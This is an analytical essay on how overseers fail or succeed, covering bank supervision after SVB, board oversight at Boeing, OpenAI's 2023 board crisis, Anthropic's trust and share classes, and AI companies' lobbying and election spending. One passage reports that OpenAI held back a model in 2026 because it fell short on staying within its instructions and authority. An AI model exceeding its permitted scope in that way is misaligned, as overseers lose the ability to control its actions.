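The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the review blame the bank's directors and managers first. They also say that supervisors failed to appreciate how vulnerable SVB was, and that their approach was "too deliberative", because staff kept gathering evidence while they sought consensus. The fourth explanation is that the Federal Reserve had weakened its rules after a 2018 law and had pushed supervisors to reduce the burden on banks. Staff said they felt they needed more proof than before to criticise a bank. Supervisory hours scheduled for SVB fell by over 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing rapidly.

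Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, ordered the review. In his letter introducing it (Federal Reserve, 2023), he admitted that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". But the change in approach had happened under his predecessor, so the fourth explanation also suited Barr. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) says that staff who hadn't directly supervised SVB wrote the review, and cautions that they had less than seven weeks and the benefit of hindsight. GAO (2023) also concluded that regulators had not escalated their actions in time. The Federal Reserve's internal watchdog likewise found in its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) that examiners had identified weaknesses but had not lowered the bank's grades until August 2022.

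A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued instead that tougher supervision alone would not help, because examiners had become something like management consultants and needed to focus on the risks that can make a bank fail. The Federal Reserve's list of the 31 findings partly supports him. About 15 concern technology, data security or outside suppliers, six concern liquidity and only one concerns interest-rate risk. However, misplaced attention doesn't explain why examiners still rated liquidity satisfactory after finding six faults in it.

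SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, the regional bank that supervised SVB. Officials considered removing him as they discussed the downgrade, but feared that this would reveal confidential information and alarm the market, according to ABA Banking Journal. The review found no evidence of unethical behaviour by supervisors. There is better evidence of influence over the rules. Becker asked the Senate in 2015 to raise the size at which banks faced stricter standards, and Congress did so in 2018. The Federal Reserve also raised its threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Carpenter and Moss's test requires the industry's action to account for a good part of the change, but many other banks and politicians wanted the same law.

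### What happens when the examiner changes or leaves

These cases can't show how lenient examiners usually are, but *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) found a way to measure it. State and federal agencies take turns examining many state-chartered American banks, using the same rules and grades. A fixed timetable sets the order, so neither the bank nor the agencies can choose a convenient examiner. If one agency consistently gives the same bank worse grades than the other does, the bank's condition is unlikely to be the reason.

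The working paper covered state banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. The later abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal examiners lowered grades almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed the downgrades by raising grades more often. Banks whose state examiners were especially lenient were more likely to get into severe trouble later, which suggests that the tougher federal grades contained useful information and were not simply too harsh.

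The researchers traced the difference to state agencies' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. An examiner who goes easy on a bank to protect lending to local farms may be making a mistake, but the bank may not have influenced her. The results also come from small banks with periodic examinations, so they don't show whether resident examiners at giant banks become lenient.

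Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied what happened after a federal office lost most of its examiners when it moved from Little Rock to Dallas in the 1980s. The office supervised savings and loan associations, which mainly make home loans. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 employees in its supervision department refused to move. Only two of those who remained were field agents, and they had almost 500 institutions to watch. At two weeks per institution, each working alone, they would have needed nearly ten years to examine them all.

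The lenders in that district then made riskier loans and grew faster than lenders elsewhere under the same rules. They also became more likely to fail, and their failures cost more because regulators took longer to close insolvent institutions. In 1986 the government sent in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks, according to Kandrac and Schlusche's slides on *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*. An earlier version of the study (2017) reports that the extra risk-taking stopped after that.

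The fall in oil prices in 1986 also hurt lenders in Texas and its neighbours, which makes the failures harder to interpret. But the fall in prices can't easily explain why the lenders had started taking more risks before then. The study is good evidence that bank supervision restrains risk, though losing nearly every examiner is a much bigger change than moving examiners out of a bank's offices.

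*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, looks at a smaller difference in attention. Supervisors give more time to the largest banks in their district, so a bank that ranks near the top of one district gets more attention than a similar bank in a district with many larger banks. The researchers matched such banks and found that those with more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. The lower risk is not what one would expect if examiners at closely watched banks were merely serving the bankers.

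### Where examiners go next

Bank examiners often take jobs at banks, which pay more. Under a simple theory of capture, examiners earn those jobs by being lenient, so more of them should leave for the industry when enforcement is weak. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested this prediction by combining career histories from people's CVs with records of enforcement actions in different states.

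They found the opposite pattern. More people left regulatory jobs when enforcement was intense, and even more joined. The researchers think banks hire former regulators for their knowledge of the rules, which is worth most when agencies are enforcing them strictly. They call this "regulatory schooling".

The evidence counts against the idea that these moves are mainly rewards for leniency. It doesn't rule out individual deals, which statewide totals would not show. Schooling could also distort regulation, because officials who expect to sell their knowledge of complicated rules have a reason to keep the rules complicated.

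Agencies also have trouble keeping staff. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of those who began working in regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who began in 2008. Better-educated staff left sooner. A ban on moving to banks would remove one temptation but might make recruitment harder. Federal law instead makes many senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined.

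### Rotation, distance and second opinions

Agencies try to prevent cultural capture by moving lead examiners to another bank after a few years. A new examiner has no friendships there to protect or past judgements to defend, but needs time to learn how the bank works.

SVB had something close to a complete rotation of examiners when it moved into the Federal Reserve's programme for larger banks in 2021. The new team issued six findings on liquidity within months. Bringing in new examiners seems to have helped, although the team was also larger and applied stricter standards. But the new examiners hesitated to give the bank a bad grade because the old team had rated it satisfactory. Rotation would probably work better if new examiners had to grade a bank before seeing its previous grade.

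State and federal agencies take turns examining small banks, which provides a regular second opinion. This works a little like the backchecks in Gujarat, because a consistent difference between the two agencies' grades can expose a lenient examiner. But the agencies can also undo each other's work, as the reversed downgrades show.

Regulators could also keep examiners out of banks' offices or have colleagues elsewhere check their work. Bloomberg News reported that a plan to stop examiners growing too close to banks was abandoned during President Trump's first term. The Federal Reserve already compares large banks by running the same examination at several of them. Fed analysts outside the team supervising SVB identified the danger of rising interest rates, but the review couldn't establish whether their work affected SVB's supervision.

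Separating the examiner from the final decision should make personal loyalty matter less. A committee of senior officials overruled Segarra's finding on Goldman, so the New York Fed already had some separation. At SVB, the San Francisco Fed formally set the grades but usually sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington. Those staff also judged the San Francisco Fed's performance, and rated its supervision of large banks "Strong" in 2022. They were therefore checking decisions they had helped make, and San Francisco had a reason to defer to them. The effect of any of these safeguards is hard to measure because agencies tend to use several at once and keep the results confidential.

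### Fewer demands since 2025

American regulators have since moved towards the House witness's view of SVB. In October 2025 two other federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed limiting formal findings mainly to practices that could cause material financial harm. The next month the Federal Reserve told supervisors, in published principles, to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on procedures and paperwork. It also planned to cut the Board's supervision and regulation staff by about 30% by the end of 2026.

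A narrower focus might have led examiners to SVB's interest-rate risk sooner. But it could also have made them slower to criticise the bank's board and internal audit, and those criticisms led to its first downgrade. Kandrac and Schlusche's results are a reason to worry about the staff cuts, although many of the Federal Reserve Board's employees write rules or review other supervisors' work, and the regional Reserve Banks employ most of the examiners.

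In November 2025 the Federal Reserve also relaxed its grading of large bank companies. Previously, a company with one "Deficient-1" grade could not count as "well managed", and supervisors presumed that they would take enforcement action. The revised rule allows one such grade and drops the presumption. In August 2022 SVB's parent company had one such grade, for governance, and passed on capital and liquidity. Under the new rule it would have counted as well managed seven months before the bank failed.

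## Corporate boards: Boeing's directors and OpenAI's

In May 2022, ten months before Silicon Valley Bank failed, examiners told the bank that its board was ineffective. Directors should be better placed than any examiner to oversee a company, since they can ask for any of its documents and dismiss its chief executive. Boeing's directors had both powers while the company was designing the 737 MAX, and shareholders later accused them of hardly asking about safety. The directors of the AI developer OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but agreed within five days to take him back.

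### The duty to monitor

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide what directors must do. Those courts rarely punish a bad decision if the directors informed themselves and had nothing personal to gain. The duty to monitor covers cases where directors made no decision because they never learned of the problem.

It comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients. Shareholders argued that the directors should have noticed. The judge thought their claim was weak, but wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that news of serious problems reaches them. Delaware's Supreme Court later said that directors break this duty if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore what it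 reports.

Shareholders seldom win such claims, which courts have described as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" (Mondaq, 2021). The law firm Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains that shareholders must show that the directors knew they weren't doing their jobs or ignored red flags, not just that a reporting system failed.

Procedure also makes these suits harder for shareholders. They sue on the company's behalf, and any money goes to the company. The board normally decides whether a company sues anyone, so the shareholders must first convince a judge that too many directors face a real risk of liability for the board to decide fairly. They have to do this before they can question witnesses, using mainly the minutes and board papers that the law lets them request.

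*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that company records can be enough for a shareholder's claim against directors to survive a motion to dismiss. In 2015, investigators linked three deaths to bacterial contamination in products from Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. A shareholder used company records to argue that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors*. The board had no food-safety committee, no regular food-safety reports and no schedule for discussing the subject, according to JD Supra. Managers had received tests showing listeria in some plants, but the minutes recorded no discussion of them. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because a board must at least "try" to set up reasonable monitoring, as quoted in the American Agricultural Law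 Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*.

Blue Bell's directors had replied that government inspectors visited the plants regularly. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court rejected this defence because obeying the inspectors' rules doesn't show that the board was monitoring anything. The defence is dangerous in a case like Boeing's, where the FAA left most of its findings on the MAX to the company's employees, so a board that relied on the FAA's approval was indirectly relying on its own staff.

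The duty is still easy to satisfy because, like the Responsible Care codes, it requires procedures rather than results. Suppose one company has no safety committee, and another has one that meets for an hour every quarter and accepts whatever slides the managers bring. Neither board knows what its engineers are worried about, but only the first is in much danger of losing a lawsuit.

### What Boeing's board did not ask

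In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the main claims against Boeing's directors. A judge at that stage assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so she did not decide whether the directors had broken their duty. Her ruling details the shareholders' allegations, many of which came from Boeing's own board papers.

According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The risks the audit committee dealt with were mostly financial. Managers had no standing instruction to report on safety, and the board set aside no regular time to discuss it. When managers mentioned safety, it was usually in passing, in reports about production and sales. The board also had no channel for hearing complaints from employees who worked on the aircraft.

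The directors therefore had no routine way of learning about the test pilot who took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS, or about the designees who felt pressured. Even the MAX's chief project engineer hadn't heard about the test pilot, and a board can't learn what senior managers don't know unless it has sources below them.

The Lion Air aircraft crashed on 29 October 2018. The board held its first call about the crash on 23 November, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 the directors decided to delay their own investigation until the official ones had finished. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed the next month. Zurn held that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure, because the board had no system for monitoring safety before the first crash and then treated that crash mainly as a public-relations and legal problem. She dismissed the claims against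 Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

*Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places the ruling in a series of cases that followed a "corporate trauma" over product safety. This timing limits what the duty can do, because shareholders have no loss to sue over if a board never discusses safety but no one is harmed.

### Who paid, and what changed

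The directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, not the victims' families, and the directors paid nothing themselves. Companies normally buy their directors' insurance, which weakens the deterrent further.

Boeing agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, to keep the jobs of chairman and chief executive separate, and to create an ombudsperson for the employees who make findings on the FAA's behalf. The ombudsperson was probably the most useful of these changes, because it gave staff a way to report pressure without going through the managers who were applying it. The board had already formed an aerospace safety committee in 2019. These measures did not prevent the loss of the door plug in January 2024, but directors could not reasonably be expected to notice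 that four bolts were missing.

*Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, a law firm's 2021 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, advises directors to monitor critical safety risks and to document the effort in records that shareholders can obtain. Such records help a board prove that it was careful, but a careless board with good legal advice can produce them too. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect records, mostly to formal papers such as minutes and board presentations, which are the documents that managers and lawyers prepare most carefully.

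Boeing's directors eventually used their strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. By then the FAA had kept the MAX grounded for nine months. Airlines, politicians and investors had lost patience with Muilenburg, and nobody influential tried to stop the board.

### OpenAI's board before the crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary, and its duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. Most directors held no shares. The company warned investors that they might never see a return and should think of their money as something like a donation.

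Three directors left in 2023, and the rest couldn't agree on replacements. That left Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. On 17 November Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said in a statement, without giving examples, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job.

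Toner said in a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told it he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman had told directors a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three GPT-4 features, but that when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the panel had approved only one.

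Sutskever gave his account in an October 2025 deposition for a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another OpenAI founder, who accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. At the outside directors' request, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever said he kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also conceded that he hadn't checked some claims with the people they concerned.

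Altman has said he strongly disagrees with Toner's recollection of events. OpenAI said Altman had owned the startup fund only temporarily and had no financial interest in it. ChatGPT began as a modest preview of technology much like what OpenAI was already selling to developers, and few people at the company expected it to matter so much. The GPT-4 example could still have been an honest mistake, but it is harder to explain as a misunderstanding about what directors wanted to know, since they were supposed to oversee a safety board's approvals.

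### Five days in November

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board. It learned of Altman's dismissal minutes before the public did. Brockman and several senior researchers resigned the same day. Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return, while the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive.

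On Monday, 20 November, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Microsoft had assured them of jobs, according to the letter. Sutskever signed too, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Late the next day, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only director from the old board to remain.

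Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened an imminent sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If an employee expected $2 million from the sale and thought there was a 50% chance that the company would fall apart if the directors stayed, their staying would cost her $1 million on average. She lost nothing by signing the letter, because she could go to Microsoft, and each further signature made the threat to leave more credible.

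Many who signed may have cared more about their colleagues, their work or Altman. The letter doesn't show which of these motives staff had, but the directors had given them very little reason not to sign and didn't release the memo or its screenshots. Shear said publicly that the board had not dismissed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety, so employees who worried about safety had no specific danger to point to.

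Toner has said that the old board acted in secret because the directors believed Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of their plans. Consulting Microsoft, senior staff or even a larger group of lawyers would have increased the chance of a leak. But the surprise left the board without support when it needed it. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which suggests that the directors badly misjudged their position.

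OpenAI's directors had found out much more about their chief executive than Boeing's directors knew about the MAX, although much of it was second-hand. They also had the legal power to dismiss him, since nobody succeeded in showing that the dismissal was invalid. But they couldn't keep the company running without its staff and its main supplier, Microsoft. Microsoft could offer those staff jobs and had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, so it could have continued much of the work elsewhere. If everyone had left for Microsoft, the charity would have lost most of its means of carrying out its mission.

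In the negotiations, the directors got Altman to stay off the new board at first and accept an independent investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion but too quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

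Altman then rejoined the board. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't judge how the firm dealt with the directors' examples. The summary doesn't contradict the main complaint, because a chief executive can mislead directors about many things without creating an unsafe product.

### The 2025 conversion and its conditions

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the charity would no longer control the business. Former employees and other critics objected, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who enforce charity law, were already examining the proposal. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the charity's control. That October it completed the conversion of the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects alongside shareholders' profits.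 The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the business, and Microsoft received about 27%.

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the conversion on several conditions:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- When the directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
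- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the foundation. It can require safety measures and halt a release, even when OpenAI's own rules would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.

The conditions give a future board an outside ally, which the directors lacked in 2023. If a chief executive ignored the safety committee, an attorney general could go to court. Employees and investors, who forced out three directors in 2023, would find it harder to overrule a state government. But the attorneys general would first have to learn about the dispute, and they have few people who can evaluate an AI model.

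The foundation was also barely separate from the company at first. Every foundation director except Kolter also served on the company's board, so when directors voted on the foundation's behalf, they were mostly supervising themselves. Staff also had more money at stake than before. An employee share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion, nearly six times the 2023 figure.

### The power to halt a release

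Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether his committee had ever stopped a release or demanded changes, saying its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders can't tell from that answer whether the committee is active or passive, and they have the same problem with INPO's secret grades.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and authority, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that researchers at the company had raised the concerns. Neither account mentions the safety committee. Managers may have acted because they expected the committee to block the release, or the committee may have had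 nothing to do with the decision. The delay shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a product, but not that its directors used their power to make it do so.

The committee depends on employees to tell it when something is wrong. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had the month before disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed the report, saying the team still existed. If staff who used to assess these risks together now work in separate product groups, directors may find it harder to get an independent view of a model's risks.

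That October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote to the committee. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, said the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to raise concerns and urged the company to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. The three denied leaking information to the press. Balesni said he had been discussing limits on hard-to-monitor AI systems with people at other companies, and that board members and senior executives knew about it. The letter is one side's account of an employment dispute, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. Either way, the committee could end up less well informed, because employees who aren't sure which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them, including with directors.

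### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, separates choosing directors from running the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the business, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that this power was to grow in stages until they could choose a majority.

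A body can have the right to fill most of a board's seats without holding a majority. In the post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer who read the company's certificate of incorporation, found that the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats in early October 2026 but had left one of them vacant. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he would have decided the outcome if the directors had split three to three with the trust's choices on one side.

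The trust's own rules are harder to examine. Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. It hasn't published the agreement that sets the thresholds, so the public can't tell how easily shareholders could overrule the trustees. Some way of overruling them is reasonable because trustees can make mistakes, but a few big investors might be able to reach a low threshold together, and a very high one would make the trust almost impossible to correct.

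On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed the prospectus for a stock-market listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | No |
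| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trustees can't manage the company or set its strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They also can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would need directors willing to dismiss him and, if the current ones refused, would first have to replace enough of them. Each co-founder has one vote on how to use the founders' share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so Amodei can't control it alone. If the founders deadlock, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

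Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, chairs the board and sits on its nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to fill that role, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Having this committee meets the most basic requirement of *Marchand*. Whether the committee learns about dangerous results early will depend on what Anthropic's staff and managers report to it.

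### What a listing would change

A stock market listing gives more people a financial reason to object when safety costs money. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected a listing to put increasing pressure on Anthropic's governance. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests, even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Investors who bought shares after reading that warning would find it harder to claim later that the company had misled them. The founders' votes also make it nearly impossible for unhappy shareholders to take control.

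Shareholders would find it easier to sue Anthropic once it is listed, however. Under Delaware law, investors who want to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against its other purposes must hold at least 2% of its shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported, that would be a stake worth $30 billion. After a listing, shares worth $2 million are enough. An investor could use this right to argue that Anthropic was neglecting safety, or that it was sacrificing too much profit. People harmed by an AI model have no such right unless they also own shares.

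A stock market listing may also weaken one of the shared interests that united OpenAI's employees in 2023, because staff who can sell shares on an ordinary trading day don't depend on a single private sale going ahead. But they would see the share price fall within minutes if the trust's directors dismissed the chief executive, and those who hadn't yet sold would have a strong reason to want him back.

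Employees may also have a formal say in such a dispute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If he is right, Anthropic's share structure gives formal power to an alliance much like the one that defeated OpenAI's board. This could protect the company from trustees who act rashly on poor information. It would also mean that trustees who discovered a serious danger would need evidence they could show to the staff, because the founders might not support them.

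## How AI companies shape the rules that bind them

Anthropic's founders, trustees and shareholders can each limit what the others do, but all of them have to obey the law. AI companies therefore try to influence laws while legislators are writing them. There is good evidence of how much effort they put into this, but it is much harder to show that they have moved policy away from the public interest, partly because their critics disagree about which direction the companies are pushing policy.

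### What policy experts have noticed

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

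| Channel | Interviews | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose America a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, briefings |
| Influence through academics | 10 | Funding university labs that can't afford enough computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained its model |
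| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives and engineers |

Seven interviews also raised influence through the media.

Agenda-setting affects which problems officials consider. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue "in the technical weeds", and compared this to debating the armed forces about their own statistics. To win such an argument, an official needs facts that the company holds.

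The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door matters. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. Others expected more such moves once rules exist, because companies will want to hire the people who wrote them. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found a similar pattern among bank regulators.

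Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. They gave examples from Europe, where companies had tried to raise the computing threshold in the AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. Some worried that rules would favour one public goal to the detriment of others. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought the idea made little sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

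Most of the 17 experts interviewed also thought that US policy on general-purpose AI had not been captured, but this was in early 2024, when the US had hardly any rules on it. The interviews are good evidence of what well-placed people had noticed, but they can't show how often each channel of influence works, because the sample was small and chosen partly for convenience.

### A hundred news articles

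In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed and urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 "capture mechanisms", such as lobbying, private meetings and exaggerating what a technology can do, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits.

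Two people read each article separately and recorded the mechanisms they found. They chose exactly the same ones for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. After discussing their disagreements, they agreed on 249 instances and left out the rest. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but so much initial disagreement suggests that another team might have produced quite different counts.

How often lobbying appeared also depended heavily on the choice of articles. It appeared in 40% of the forum articles (about ten) and 3% of the Reuters articles (about two). Press coverage can't show how common lobbying is, because reporters rarely hear about private meetings and write a great deal about summits.

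The list is also very broad. Outside the mechanisms that concern public debate, the most frequent category was breaking or stretching existing laws, including copyright and privacy laws, but a company can do this without influencing the people who write or enforce them. The list also includes officials repeating industry arguments, though an official may sincerely believe that strict rules would hold back innovation.

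Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their work is descriptive and can't link any mechanism to a regulatory outcome. The study is useful as a list of mechanisms to investigate, but its evidence doesn't support their call to treat capture as an emergency.

### Comments on proposed rules

Wagner's account of information capture predicts that companies will overwhelm an agency with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. They checked a language model's accuracy against documents they had marked by hand, then used it to extract every source cited in each comment.

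Businesses cited relatively little evidence. In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

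That conclusion is reasonable for citations, but the study could easily have missed the problem Wagner described. Wagner was worried about the volume of material, whereas the study adjusted for the length of comments and excluded reports attached to them. A business can also submit its own technical claims without citing anyone. The study also did not measure whether comments changed the final rules. It mentions Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

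The same researchers point out that businesses have greater advantages elsewhere, including in lobbying.

### Lobbyists and election money

Anthropic first registered to lobby the US government in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chip maker Nvidia $2.15 million. These were records for all three, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reported that older technology companies still spend more, with Google regularly spending over $3 million a quarter. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members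 of Congress, according to Fortune (2026).

Official lobbying filings list the subjects a company raised, but often not what it wanted. OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for competitors that share information. This could let developers warn each other about a dangerous flaw, or help them coordinate against a newcomer. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that the amounts spent on lobbying don't show that any public decision changed.

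AI money also went into the November 2026 congressional elections through two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Stricter AI rules | Light federal rules |
| Backers include | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen |
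| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. In a harder contest, it spent more than $4.1 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

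The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost even though his side spent nearly twice as much, so money alone is unlikely to explain the result. The campaign could still make other legislators afraid that writing such a law might draw similar spending against them. It also had a downside for the industry, as Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

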